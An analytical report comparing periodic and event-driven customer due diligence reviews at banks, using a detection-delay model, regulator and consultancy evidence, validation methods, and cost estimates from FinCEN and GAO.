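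It also seems unwise to let the trigger alone set the level of review. EY places a new beneficial owner near the light end of its range, which would suit a founder who passes shares to a daughter. But Calder's new owner lived abroad, held the shares through a holding company and planned to pay suppliers in two more countries. A maintenance review would be a reasonable start for Calder if the analyst could escalate it on learning those facts, as Pega's software allows.

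Sometimes the customer does not answer. If a firm could not obtain updated information, AMLA's draft let it temporarily suspend or restrict transactions before ending the relationship, as long as it kept the risks under control. This lets the bank press an unresponsive customer without immediately closing the account.

### Two restaurants in Charlotte

EY illustrates the difference between the approaches with two invented restaurants in Charlotte, North Carolina. Each took out a ten-year loan from the same bank in 2019. ABC Restaurant has only the loan, and nothing about it has caused concern, so the bank rates it low-risk and plans to refresh its file in 2024. XYZ Restaurant also has a current account and a cash vault service, which businesses use to deposit and order banknotes. In 2020 the bank's monitoring system raised three alerts because XYZ's use of the vault service differed materially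 from what the bank expected. The bank rates XYZ medium-risk and plans to refresh its file in 2022.

Under calendar-based review, both restaurants get the same full refresh, but on different dates. XYZ's refresh may happen up to two years after the alerts. Someone at the bank would check the alerts for signs of crime in the meantime. But if monitoring and KYC are separate, as they are at most banks, XYZ's file could continue to show much less cash than the restaurant now handles.

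With triggers, the bank reviews XYZ when the alerts come in and asks only whether it can still understand what the account is for. If, for example, the restaurant filled up after a critic praised the food, the bank records that it now expects more cash. If XYZ has no good explanation, the bank looks further. The bank doesn't review ABC until it has a reason to, such as ABC mentioning a new owner when it asks to add a signatory.

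Triggers work well for XYZ because the relevant change shows up in the bank's own data. They are harder to rely on for ABC, which has only a loan, because the bank can observe little apart from the repayments. Suppose ABC's owner sells the restaurant in 2021 without telling the bank, and the new owner keeps paying on time. The scheduled review in 2024 gives the bank a chance to find out. A bank that relies on triggers alone may not find out before the loan ends in 2029, unless an outside source tells it.

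AMLA's final guidelines address customers like ABC. Even for a low-risk customer with no activity, a lighter review can include checking business registers for changes in ownership or control, as Abbott Pugh notes. This check is inexpensive where a good register exists, so it is less promising for North Carolina's restaurants.

### How long does a change go unnoticed?

A simple model shows what a bank gains and loses when it replaces frequent scheduled reviews with triggers. The model is illustrative and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

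If a bank reviews customers every T months and changes are spread evenly through the interval, the average delay between a change and the next review is T/2 months, or 18 months for a three-year cycle.

Now suppose that the bank relies on triggers and keeps a backstop review every B months. The model also needs the trigger sensitivity, s, and the trigger delay, d. The delay is the time from the change to its discovery when a trigger works, and includes the wait for the data feed, the queue and the analyst. The share s of changes comes to light after d months. The remaining share, 1 − s, waits for the backstop, which takes B/2 months on average. The average delay over all changes is therefore

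s·d + (1 − s)·B/2.

With a trigger delay of one month and a backstop every 60 months, a sensitivity of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6 months, which beats the calendar's 18. A sensitivity of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.4 months, slightly worse than the calendar. The two approaches break even when

s = (B − T) / (B − 2d),

which here is 24/58, or about 0.41.

| Arrangement | Average delay | Changes still unnoticed after one year | After three years |
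|---|---|---|---|
| Review every 36 months, no triggers | 18 months | 67% | 0% |
| Triggers with s = 0.6, backstop every 60 months | 12.6 months | 32% | 16% |
| Triggers with s = 0.4, backstop every 60 months | 18.4 months | 48% | 24% |
| Triggers with s = 0.6, reviews still every 36 months | 7.8 months | 27% | 0% |
| Triggers with s = 0.6, no backstop | No finite average | 40% | 40% |

Without a backstop, the bank never finds the changes that its triggers miss. If the triggers have a sensitivity of 0.6, four in ten changes stay out of the file for as long as the customer remains with the bank.

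The average also hides a difference in how long the slowest detections take. Triggers with a five-year backstop uncover many changes quickly but leave some undetected for years. Even with a sensitivity of 0.4, fewer changes remain unnoticed after one year than under the calendar, but a quarter of all changes remain unnoticed after three years, when the calendar would have caught them all. A bank worried mostly about stale files might accept that, but a bank worried about a criminal owner having undisturbed access to an account for years should not.

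The fastest arrangement in the table keeps the existing three-year review cycle and adds triggers. Moving scheduled reviews from every three years to every five adds almost five months to the average delay but reduces the number of scheduled reviews by 40 percent. The longer interval saves work and the triggers speed up discovery, although sales material for perpetual KYC tends to present the two effects as a single improvement.

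The break-even point also depends on how often the bank reviewed the customer before. For a high-risk customer with annual reviews, switching to triggers with a five-year backstop shortens the average delay only if sensitivity exceeds about 0.83. For a low-risk customer already on a five-year cycle, the interval stays the same, so triggers of any sensitivity help. This supports EY's advice to keep scheduled reviews for the highest-risk customers.

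Comparing triggers with a pure calendar slightly overstates their benefit, because most banks already react to some events. If a bank on a three-year cycle already catches 20 percent of changes through triggers within a month, its average delay is 14.6 months. To match that delay, a new system with a five-year backstop needs triggers that catch about 53 percent of changes.

### When reviews fail and customers hide

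The model assumes that a review always catches the change. Safety engineers use a similar model without that assumption. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, divide dangerous faults in safety equipment into three kinds: those that built-in diagnostics detect at once, those that only a scheduled test detects, and those that are discovered only when the equipment is needed. The share of faults that the diagnostics catch corresponds to trigger sensitivity, and the interval between tests corresponds to the backstop. In their worked cases, the diagnostics catch 25 or 50 percent of faults, and the scheduled tests can reveal 70 or 90 percent of the rest.

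If each bank review had a 70 percent chance of catching an outstanding change, regardless of what earlier reviews had missed, the average delay under the three-year calendar would rise from 18 months to about 33. With triggers at a sensitivity of 0.6 and a five-year backstop, it would rise from 12.6 months to about 23. The break-even sensitivity would hardly change, because poor reviews lengthen the delay under both approaches. Careless reviewing is therefore a serious problem for a bank, but it gives little reason to prefer either approach.

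The assumption that sensitivity is the same for all customers is more harmful. Deloitte warns that outside data are scarce for wealthy individuals and the private companies they invest through. Triggers will therefore work less well for these customers even if they are honest, and often worse still if they are trying to hide something.

Suppose that a bank's triggers catch 60 percent of changes overall. Nine in ten changes happen at customers who are open about them, and the triggers catch 65 percent of these. The rest happen at customers who conceal them, and the triggers catch 15 percent. The average delay is still 12.6 months, so the bank can truthfully report an improvement on 18. The delay has fallen to about 11 months for open customers, but it has risen from 18 months to almost 26 for the concealed changes that anti-money-laundering law exists to catch.

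Concealment reduces sensitivity because customers control many of the signals. Someone who wants to hide their purchase of Calder can keep the sisters as signatories, keep paying the supplier in Norway, hold off on new business for a few months and tell the office manager not to write any letters. AMLA's guidelines say that monitoring should be able to detect networks that may point to hidden ownership or control, but triggers have very little to detect when a company changes nothing visible.

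A customer may also choose when to make a change. The model assumes changes are spread evenly through the interval, but customers usually notice a scheduled review, because the bank writes to them with questions, and they can guess when the next one is due. Game theorists have studied this problem in arms control. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic model in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can count the inspections and choose when to break the rules. In the classic model, both sides act at random while inspections remain, because either would lose by being predictable.

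If a bank reviews customers on fixed dates, a buyer who takes over a company just after its review can expect nearly 36 months without another one under the three-year calendar, and nearly 60 months under a five-year backstop. The 36-month wait is twice the average in the simple model. If the bank varied the dates but kept the same average interval, the buyer would wait just as long on average but could not predict how long. In the EU, the varied intervals would have to stay within the legal maximum.

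Even a well-timed review may achieve little against a determined customer. If the sisters agreed to pose as the owners, they would confirm their shares in writing whenever the bank asked, and the reviewer would record that nothing had changed. Both event-driven and scheduled reviews would then miss the deception. To catch it, a bank has to check the answers against evidence the customer does not control.

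## Does event-driven review detect more than periodic review?

The best-known figure on this question comes from a 2020 paper by EY. At one unnamed institution, fewer than 0.1 percent of scheduled reviews changed how the institution handled a customer's risk. EY calls this "differentiated risk management", which covers essentially the outcomes that count toward review yield, such as a higher risk rating or the end of the relationship. At that rate, 35,000 scheduled reviews a year would produce fewer than 35 such outcomes.

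EY did not give the number of reviews, the period, the type of customers or the institution's counting method. It also sells advice on replacing scheduled reviews. Its broader claim that nearly all scheduled reviews are administrative is based on its client work and industry feedback. A very low yield is still believable, because most companies do not change hands or enter a new line of business in any given year.

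### What a low yield leaves open

A low review yield means that a bank does a lot of work for each change it acts on, but the low yield could have several causes. The customers may hardly have changed. Transaction monitoring or an office manager may have alerted the bank to the important changes before the scheduled review. Or the reviewers may have missed changes.

Reviews may find so little because reviewers are careless. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, cite a 2011 survey in which the British regulator found that over half of banks had failed to carry out required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some banks excused the lapses by saying that the customers were "very nice". If carelessness is the reason, triggers that send more cases to the same reviewers will not help much.

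EY's measure also leaves out some useful results. Suppose a scheduled review had revealed Calder's new owner, and the bank had looked into the owner and kept the rating at medium. The review would have counted as administrative, although the bank could now screen the right person against sanctions lists. The measure leaves out deterrence too. A criminal who expects a review next year may take the money to another bank, and the first bank's records will never show it. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, which may be small because a customer can prepare for a review.

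Switching from scheduled to triggered reviews can raise a bank's yield, the share of reviews that find a meaningful change, while reducing the number of changes it finds. Suppose 100 of a bank's customers change in ways that matter each year. The bank carries out 35,000 scheduled reviews and finds 35 of the changes, a yield of 0.1 percent. It then switches to triggers, which lead to 1,000 reviews and find 30 changes, a yield of 3 percent. Reviews that start from a sign of change will nearly always have a higher yield than reviews of everyone, so a low yield from scheduled reviews doesn't show that triggers would find more. To compare how much the two approaches detect, a bank needs to know how many changes each one missed.

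The average yield may also conceal large differences between customers. If all 35 results came from the bank's 5,000 yearly reviews of high-risk customers, the yield was 0.7 percent for that group and zero for everyone else. In that case, the bank could drop many reviews of low-risk customers and lose little, even without new triggers. EY advises banks to start by measuring how often their own reviews raise a risk rating, and whether the updates concern facts that affect the rating. A bank that breaks those results down by risk level would learn far more than from EY's single percentage.

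### What banks and consultancies have reported

No published study appears to have compared how many relevant changes periodic and event-driven review find among comparable customers. Banks may have made such comparisons privately. The public evidence is mostly before-and-after results for new software.

Some of the more detailed results come from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks. Its *Regtech Adoption Practice Guide Issue #2* (2021), co-written with KPMG, and its *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describe the experience of unnamed banks. *Reimagining KYC*, by the consulting firm Capgemini, gives figures for early adopters of perpetual KYC. In the table, a false positive is an alert or search result that turns out to be harmless or to concern someone else.

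| Who made the change | What they changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A global bank that monitors over a billion transactions a month (HKMA, 2026) | Machine learning instead of fixed rules for spotting suspicious activity | 60 percent fewer false positives, and two to four times as much suspicious activity detected |
| A large bank, for commercial customers in Hong Kong (HKMA, 2026) | Machine learning instead of fixed rules for rating customers | 42 percent of customers moved from medium to high risk; the bank investigated 70 percent of these and ended relationships with 40 percent |
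| A bank with a backlog of periodic reviews (HKMA, 2021) | Automated instead of manual research on customers | Close to 95 percent of false positives eliminated |
| Early adopters of perpetual KYC (Capgemini) | Event-driven instead of scheduled reviews | 20 to 40 percent fewer false positives, and 70 to 90 percent of periodic review work removed |

The Hong Kong figures appear to come from the banks themselves, which had invested in the systems, and HKMA published them to encourage other banks to adopt similar technology. Capgemini sells perpetual KYC projects. The banks, HKMA and Capgemini therefore all had reason to present the new systems favourably.

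The global bank's result is the most impressive, but it comes from replacing one transaction monitoring system with another and does not depend on how often the bank reviewed customer files. HKMA does not explain how the bank counted suspicious activity. However, the bank had to persuade several regulators that the new system would detect risk at least as well as the old one, so it presumably has more detailed comparisons than the published summary.

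The commercial bank's result is closer to event-driven review. Its software scores existing customers on their payments, behaviour and links to others, and a high score can start a due diligence review. The bank was looking for shell companies, which have no real business of their own, and for mule accounts, which criminals use to pass money along. HKMA doesn't say what group the 42 percent is a share of. If it were all the bank's commercial customers in Hong Kong, the bank would have dropped about a sixth of them, so the figure more likely refers to a smaller group the bank had already selected. It is also unclear whether the bank ended relationships with 40 percent of the re-rated customers or with 40 percent of those it investigated, which would be 28 percent of the re-rated group.

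Either share is hundreds of times the yield that EY reported for scheduled reviews. But EY's institution reviewed everyone who came due, while the Hong Kong bank investigated customers its software had picked out. HKMA gives no results for customers who stayed at medium risk, so we can't tell how many shell companies the software missed. The results also don't show what a scheduled review of the re-rated customers would have found. They do suggest that the bank's old ratings were a poor guide to how often each customer needed a review.

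HKMA's 2026 report also describes a regional bank that gives each customer a continuously updated risk score between 0 and 1. The bank added the score to its periodic reviews to improve detection, and contrasts this with systems that replace periodic reviews to reduce the number of reviews. HKMA gives no detection figures for this bank, but the bank's choice fits the delay model, in which adding triggers to an existing schedule gives the shortest average delay.

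Capgemini's figures measure workload, not detection. A bank that stops doing 90 percent of its scheduled reviews will remove roughly 90 percent of the work, however well the triggers that replace them perform, though its costs may not fall in proportion. Capgemini also concedes that few institutions have adopted perpetual KYC from end to end, so evidence about its results is limited.

Sellers of these systems are sometimes more cautious in interviews. Don Johnson, an EY principal listed as a contact in the firm's 2020 paper, said in *Always-On Compliance* (Romeo, 2025) that periodic reviews of institutional clients were labour-intensive and "not particularly effective". But Johnson added that reliable sources of triggers were not widespread and that global banks could not depend entirely on triggers. Guidehouse also criticises scheduled reviews, but warns that banks without good triggers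 may replace inefficiency with blind spots.

### Why detection is hard to measure

A bank can't calculate what share of its criminal customers it detects unless it knows how many it has. Fraud is easier to measure because victims often complain. HKMA's *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023) describes a bank that ran machine learning alongside its existing fraud rules and identified confirmed cases that it would previously have missed. Another bank tracks its false-negative rate, the share of real fraud cases that its controls miss. Money laundering and concealed company purchases usually leave no victim who will report them to the bank.

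Banks therefore often test new systems against cases that the old ones found. One bank in HKMA's 2021 guide used machine learning to sort its customers into finer groups and set new alert thresholds for each. Alerts fell by half, and the bank checked that the new thresholds would still produce the alerts that had led to reports to the authorities. This is a sensible precaution, but the test covers only cases the old system found, so it can't reveal customers that both systems miss.

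Counting suspicious activity reports does not solve the problem either. The global bank in HKMA's 2026 report filed more than 137,000 of them worldwide in 2025, but that number doesn't show how many concerned actual crime. A bank can file more reports because it detects more, because its customers commit more crime, or because it has become more afraid of being punished for not filing. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) found that a bank's business incentives matter as well. They used the expansion of shale gas in unrelated states to isolate the effect of banks' growth on their reporting, and found that banks with more shale growth filed fewer reports. If a bank switched to event-driven review just as its business boomed, its reports might fall even if the new system was better at detecting crime.

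Alert counts are ambiguous for a similar reason. A digital bank in HKMA's 2026 report began checking account applicants' photographs for the same face or room appearing in several applications. Its transaction monitoring alerts fell by 25 percent, largely because it was turning away more suspicious applicants at signup. Another bank could get the same fall by raising its alert thresholds and missing more crime.

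Even a real improvement in detection can be hard to attribute to the change in timing. A bank that moves to event-driven review usually cleans up its data, buys new software and retrains its staff at about the same time. The regional bank in Hong Kong combined its data stores and retrained staff to investigate instead of simply applying rules. Better data alone might have improved its scheduled reviews. To isolate the effect of timing, a bank would have to give both approaches the same data and equally capable staff.

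### What happened when researchers posed as risky customers

The strongest experiments on due diligence avoid some of these problems because the researchers invented the customers and knew how risky they should look. In an early experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients would ask for identity documents, as international rules require. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

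In a later experiment, Findley and colleagues set up twelve companies and used them to approach 12,000 banks and other financial intermediaries in every country. They randomly assigned each recipient to one of the companies. They drew on regulators' manuals to vary the apparent risk, through the company's country of incorporation and the wording of the email. They also varied the expected turnover, from $500,000 to $30 million. The main outcome was whether the recipient was willing to offer a corporate account.

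*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found at most marginal differences between the risky companies and the harmless ones in how often banks replied, offered their services or properly identified the owners. The promised turnover made no significant difference either. Scholars surveyed beforehand had expected banks to respond to risk. The researchers favour the explanation that banks handle these requests through organisational scripts, standard routines that leave employees little room to judge individual cases.

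These experiments test how firms treat a prospective customer. They do not test later reviews, because the bank has no earlier file, no payment history and no change to discover. A bank that answers a risky email with an offer might still run stricter checks before opening the account, or watch the customer closely afterwards. To test periodic or event-driven review in the same way, researchers would have to open real accounts, use them for months, change the companies' owners and wait, perhaps for years. They would almost certainly need the banks or a supervisor to cooperate.

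The results still matter for choosing between periodic and event-driven review. If banks pay little attention to risk at signup, the initial rating is a weak basis for deciding how often to review a customer. That favors triggers, which can bring a wrongly rated customer to the bank's attention early. But if the underlying problem is routine, it could affect event-driven reviews too. An employee may work through a standard list of questions about a change of owner with no more curiosity than in a scheduled review.

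### Running both systems on the same customers

The most direct way to compare the two approaches is to apply both to the same customers. A bank would choose a random group, continue their scheduled reviews and let the triggers run as well. The scheduled reviewers would work from copies of the files made before any trigger went off, so they could not see what the triggers had revealed. A separate team would act on the triggers immediately, because the bank cannot let an experiment delay its response to evidence that a customer has changed.

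Suppose the triggers reveal 60 relevant changes and the scheduled reviews reveal 50, with 30 changes on both lists. The triggers caught 30 of the 50 changes that the reviews found, which suggests a trigger sensitivity of 60 percent. The reviews caught 30 of the 60 changes that the triggers found, or 50 percent. If the two methods miss changes independently of each other, the estimated total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100 changes.

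Together the two methods found 80, so they both missed about 20. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that the two methods miss changes independently, which is optimistic because a customer who hides a change well may go undetected by both. If the same customers tend to escape both, the true total is higher than the estimate, and both methods are less sensitive than they appear. The comparison would still show how many changes each method found that the other missed, and how much sooner the triggers found the changes that both found.

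Banks have already run smaller comparisons of this kind. The bank with the backlog in HKMA's 2021 guide gave its supplier a sample of customers that varied in risk, size, type and location. The supplier ran the sample through the research software and compared the results with the bank analysts' findings, partly to see whether the software had missed anything. The bank thought that, if the software proved reliable over time, it might reconsider the review cycle for customers who were not high-risk. HKMA says the trial increased the bank's confidence but does not say how many changes the software or the analysts missed.

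Banks in the EU may soon have to produce more evidence. According to CMS, AMLA's June 2026 draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring called for a documented transition and validation framework when a firm materially changes its monitoring approach. Under the draft, advanced technology alone did not prove that monitoring worked. Running periodic and event-driven review in parallel would be a natural way to validate a move to event-driven review. If supervisors collected the results in a common format, they could publish them without naming the banks.

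EY recommends beginning with a pilot on lower-risk customers whose details seldom change. This is prudent for testing software, but such a group will have few changes for either method to find, so a smooth pilot provides very little evidence about detection. A bank that wants to measure detection should include plenty of private companies with complicated or foreign ownership.

### Re-checking customers who set off no triggers

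A bank that has dropped scheduled reviews can still estimate what it is missing. Each year it can fully review a random sample of customers who set off no trigger, using evidence that the customers do not control.

As an illustration, take a bank with 100,000 customers. In one year its triggers correctly identify changes at 1,425 of them, and 95,000 customers set off no trigger at all. The bank reviews a random 3,000 of the 95,000 and finds 30 with a relevant change that it had not known about, or 1 percent. That implies about 950 missed changes among all the quiet customers, and a trigger sensitivity of

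1,425 / (1,425 + 950) = 0.6.

With this sample size, the share of quiet customers with a missed change could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 1.4 percent, which puts sensitivity between roughly 52 and 68 percent. That whole range is above the delay model's break-even point of 41 percent, so the sample would be large enough to show that triggers with a five-year backstop have a shorter average delay than a three-year calendar. If the bank found no changes in the 3,000 reviews, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.1 percent.

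A similar method has been proposed in transaction monitoring. The bank in HKMA's 2021 guide that regrouped its customers planned to draw random cases from below its alert thresholds and have investigators review them "blind", without knowing which cases had triggered an alert. For customer reviews, 3,000 extra files a year would burden a small bank. But that is less than a tenth of the 35,000 scheduled reviews in the earlier example, and it would let the bank measure sensitivity, which the full schedule did not.

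### Planting changes to see who notices

A supervisor or a bank's own auditors can also insert an invented change into the system and check whether the system detects it. They know the right answer in advance, so they can be sure of what the system missed.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already tests sanctions screening by having firms run an artificial data set through their systems to see whether the systems identify the sanctioned parties in it, according to the trade association UK Finance. This shows how often the systems identify the right party, which firms could hardly learn by counting the alerts they receive. The systems did so in 90 percent of exact-match alerts but in only 75 percent of alerts where the name was a variant, such as a slightly different spelling, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

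To test event-driven review, someone could add an invented company to the bank's customer records and then send a change of owner through the register feed. The test would show whether the system matched the change to the right file, whether the rules started a review and how long an analyst took to raise the customer's rating. Sending several versions of the change would show which ones were missed. The bank could also put the same invented customers through its scheduled reviews, as long as the reviewers didn't know which files were tests.

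The FCA is also developing test data for transaction monitoring (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report*). The team added known laundering patterns to anonymised bank data, then generated an artificial data set that preserves the statistical character of the original. The patterns include payments just below reporting thresholds and money that returns to its starting point through intermediaries. The team varied the patterns, and established methods found some of them more easily than others. Because the software generates each transaction independently, while laundering often depends on a sequence of payments, the team also picked artificial accounts from the generated data and built the laundering patterns into them.

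Gosland and colleagues warn that such data can contain only the laundering methods that experts already know, and that firms may tune their systems to the test without getting better at detecting anything else. Planted ownership changes would have a similar weakness. A tester who adds a sale to the register feed learns whether the bank reacts to a reported sale, but a real buyer may never report the sale to the register.

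## What does it cost, and does it save money?

A bank might adopt event-driven review to save money even if it didn't expect to detect more. No official study appears to have compared its cost with that of periodic review. But the US government has estimated the cost of customer checks in general, which helps in judging the savings that consultants promise.

### FinCEN's estimate for the 2016 rule

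In the cost-benefit analysis published with its 2016 due diligence rule, FinCEN estimated that the rule would cost $153 million to $287 million a year from 2016 to 2025, in 2014 dollars and with future costs discounted at 7 percent a year. These amounts cover staff training, new written procedures and the extra time it takes to open an account.

Account opening makes up roughly three quarters of the total. FinCEN assumed that companies would open 8 million accounts a year and that questions about owners would add 20 to 40 minutes to each. At the wages FinCEN used, 20 minutes cost the bank $5.59 and the customer $7.57, or about $105 million a year for all the accounts.

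FinCEN was much less sure about the cost of computer systems. It obtained only five estimates, and they were inconsistent. A small credit union expected to spend $50,000 to $70,000, while two larger ones expected to spend $23,270 and $11,500. A large bank expected to spend $20 million. FinCEN thought the total for all institutions might be in the low to middle billions of dollars, and used $10 billion as an upper bound.

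Because FinCEN could not measure the rule's benefits, it calculated how much crime the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. The Treasury estimated the proceeds of financial crime in the United States at $300 billion a year. To break even, the rule had to reduce those proceeds by between 0.16 and 0.6 percent in each of the ten years. The higher figure applies if computer systems cost the full $10 billion. The Treasury believed the rule would do better than that, but it had no direct evidence because the United States had never had a similar requirement. The threshold is low mainly because $300 billion is so large, and almost any rule costing a few hundred million dollars a year would look easy to justify by the same comparison.

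The analysis did not estimate the cost of updating customer files after signup, which FinCEN regarded as an existing duty. This is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in reviews. One small bank complained that it would have to spend thousands of dollars on software to track its customers' owners. FinCEN replied that the rule required no such system, so a US bank that buys data feeds and trigger software does so by choice.

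### What eleven banks spent in 2018

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected costs from eleven banks and credit unions. Its report *Anti-Money Laundering* (GAO-20-574, 2020) found that each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018 on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. Customer due diligence averaged 29 percent of these costs, with a range of 15 to 59 percent, and was the most expensive requirement for the four largest banks. GAO warns that its results cannot be generalised to other banks.

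The 29 percent includes checks at signup, extra checks on high-risk customers and later updates, and GAO does not give a separate figure for periodic reviews. On these averages, a bank that stopped all its periodic reviews would save less than 29 percent of its compliance costs, probably much less. Small banks have less to save in dollars, although compliance takes a larger share of their operating expenses. The share was about 2 percent at the three smallest banks and about 0.6 percent at the three largest.

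GAO's figures show that automation can save staff time. Two community banks checked the records for about 6,300 and 5,000 funds transfers by hand, which accounted for 13 and 16 percent of their compliance costs. Two of the largest banks each handled more than a million transfers, mostly with automated checks, and spent very little staff time on them. One small credit union needed about eight hours to search its records by hand for the names on each list it received from FinCEN, while most of the other institutions used software and needed an hour or less. But these are simple matching tasks, and software can confirm that a transfer record is complete more easily than it can judge whether a new owner makes Calder riskier.

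### Newer figures are mostly estimates

FinCEN's latest estimate is that the average bank or credit union spends about $598,700 a year on its anti-money-laundering programme, and that together they spend between $3.7 billion and $5.4 billion a year. These figures come from the economic analysis in its April 2026 proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (Federal Register, 2026). FinCEN applied a method similar to GAO's to data from the end of 2024 rather than surveying banks again, and it concedes that public data on these costs are scarce.

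The same analysis adds ongoing due diligence to FinCEN's paperwork estimates, which had left it out since 2016, probably through a clerical oversight. FinCEN now allows 50 hours a year for each institution it counts, namely mutual funds and banks without a federal regulator. This figure is an accounting convention and cannot describe a large bank, because a bank with 35,000 reviews a year would have about five seconds for each.

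A new Treasury survey of compliance costs may provide better data, but it will not cover banks at first. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that FinCEN will pilot the survey with money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, and may then extend it to other firms. In the American Fintech Council's *Joint Comment Letter*, nearly 40 percent of the members surveyed said they spend more than $1 million a year on anti-money-laundering staff. But the council represents financial technology companies that want lighter rules, and members with high costs had the most reason to answer.

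Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025), cites a 2024 survey that put the financial sector's compliance costs above $60 billion a year, more than ten times FinCEN's estimate for banks and credit unions. Part of the gap must come from coverage, since the survey was not limited to banks. But FinCEN's estimate for all the types of firm it regulates is still only a little over $6 billion, and it covers only reporting and record-keeping. A seller can make a percentage saving look much larger by applying it to $60 billion, so a bank would do better to start from its own accounts.

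### When do triggers cost less than scheduled reviews?

A hypothetical bank that carries out 100,000 periodic reviews a year at $500 each spends $50 million. If 0.1 percent of those reviews produce a useful result, roughly the rate EY reported for one institution, the bank gets 100 useful results at $500,000 each.

The bank then considers replacing the reviews with triggers. It expects 300,000 triggers a year. Software can close some of them for $1 each, and staff must handle the rest at $400 each. If p is the share of triggers that need a person, the yearly cost is

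300,000 × [(1 − p) × $1 + p × $400].

| Share closed automatically | Triggers handled by staff | Yearly cost | Compared with $50 million for periodic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15,000 | $6.3 million | $43.7 million less |
| 90% | 30,000 | $12.3 million | $37.7 million less |
| 75% | 75,000 | $30.2 million | $19.8 million less |
| 50% | 150,000 | $60.2 million | $10.2 million more |

The bank breaks even when staff handle about 42 percent of triggers. Each additional percentage point adds about $1.2 million a year to costs. The cost of closing a trigger automatically has little effect, so the bank should focus on how many triggers reach its staff and how long each one takes to handle.

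The $500 price suits a company with complicated ownership better than an ordinary consumer. The banks GAO studied spent $5 to $44 on due diligence for each new account, mostly in staff time. But if a review cost $50 and a staff-handled trigger $40, the bank would still break even with staff handling about 40 percent of triggers. The break-even point depends mainly on how many triggers replace each review and on the cost of handling a trigger relative to that of a review.

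Staff might also handle many triggers quickly. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 transaction alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine suspicious activity reports. It spent an average of $4,088 per report, but only about $5 per alert before software costs, because staff dismissed nearly all the alerts early. If half of the invented bank's triggers needed a person, the new system would still be cheaper than the old one as long as handling each of them cost less than about $332 on average. But staff under pressure to keep the average down may dismiss the triggers that matter.

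Cost per useful result, like review yield, can improve while the bank detects less. With 90 percent of triggers closed automatically, the bank would spend less than $500,000 per useful result even if it found only 25 a year instead of 100.

### Savings that sellers claim

Capgemini, which sells such projects, reports a 70 to 90 percent cut in periodic review work. At the invented bank, that would leave 10,000 to 30,000 scheduled reviews a year, costing $5 million to $15 million. If software closed 90 percent of triggers, the bank would save $22.7 million to $32.7 million, or 45 to 65 percent of its old spending. If software closed only half of them, the bank would spend $15 million to $25 million more than before. Capgemini's claim could be accurate in both cases, because it doesn't count the work that triggers create.

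The Hong Kong bank that had invested in automating its research on customers reported eliminating close to 95 percent of false positives. Software can dismiss a search result about the wrong person, but someone still has to assess a true report, such as the one about Calder's new owner. The invented bank's costs would fall to $6.3 million if 95 percent of its triggers were as easy to dismiss as false positives.

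EY, which sells advice on switching to perpetual checks, wants software to resolve events by default. That would reduce costs, but any promised saving is little more than a guess until the bank has tested what share of events software can safely resolve. It could do this by running its proposed rules on last year's data and having experienced analysts check a sample of the events the rules would have closed.

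### The cost of changing over

A bank has to pay for the change before it saves anything, and updating old customer records is likely to be a large part of the cost. In 2016, FinCEN decided not to make banks collect ownership information for all existing accounts. It expected that such a requirement would bring larger benefits but also substantial labour costs. A bank that adopts triggers takes on some of this work voluntarily, because the system can't check a company register for changes in ownership if the file of a customer from before 2018 names no owners.

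Linking systems also costs money. FinCEN noted that storing ownership information and producing it on request is cheaper than integrating it with other databases, and event-driven review depends on integration. Small banks may be able to share the expense, because a software supplier can upgrade one platform and sell it to hundreds of clients. But some suppliers told the Treasury that they would charge extra for the 2016 changes, even though their contracts normally covered regulatory updates, and that they would have to delay other projects.

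GAO found that the cost of a change can vary widely. The largest bank in its study spent an estimated $3.7 million between 2016 and 2018 to start asking companies about their owners. It assigned two senior employees to the project for two years, updated its systems and trained about 4,000 people. A small credit union that opened a single company account in 2018 spent less than $100. Both institutions were adding one set of questions at account opening, so a full move to event-driven review would presumably cost far more.

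Forecasts of these costs deserve caution. The $3.7 million is well below the $20 million that a large bank had told FinCEN it expected to spend on computer systems alone. The two figures may come from different banks with different systems, but firms that oppose a rule have reason to forecast high costs, and a department that wants its own project approved has reason to forecast low ones.

Data subscriptions and software licences are ongoing costs. The ten banks in GAO's study that used specialised compliance software paid between about $1,000 and $3.4 million a year for it. Training costs come mostly at the start. In FinCEN's analysis, training cost at least $211 million in the first year and no more than about $24 million in the second.

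Suppose the invented bank keeps 20,000 scheduled reviews a year as a backstop, at a cost of $10 million a year, and pays $5 million a year for data and software. It spends $20 million on cleaning records and linking systems. For the first year, it runs the triggers alongside all its usual reviews to check that the triggers work.

If software closes 90 percent of triggers, the bank's yearly running costs fall by $22.7 million, from $50 million to $27.3 million. The changeover costs $37.3 million, including $17.3 million for triggers and data during the year of double running. The bank recovers this about twenty months after the double running ends. If software closes only 75 percent, the yearly saving shrinks to $4.8 million and the changeover costs $55.2 million, which takes nearly twelve years to recover. The bank would probably have replaced the software by then.

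### What customers pay

Customers' time accounted for close to half of the costs FinCEN could quantify in its 2016 analysis. FinCEN's February 2026 order should reduce this burden, though the SBA Office of Advocacy gives no estimate of the savings in its notice. On the 2016 assumptions, each request a bank no longer makes saves the customer about $8 to $15 worth of time.

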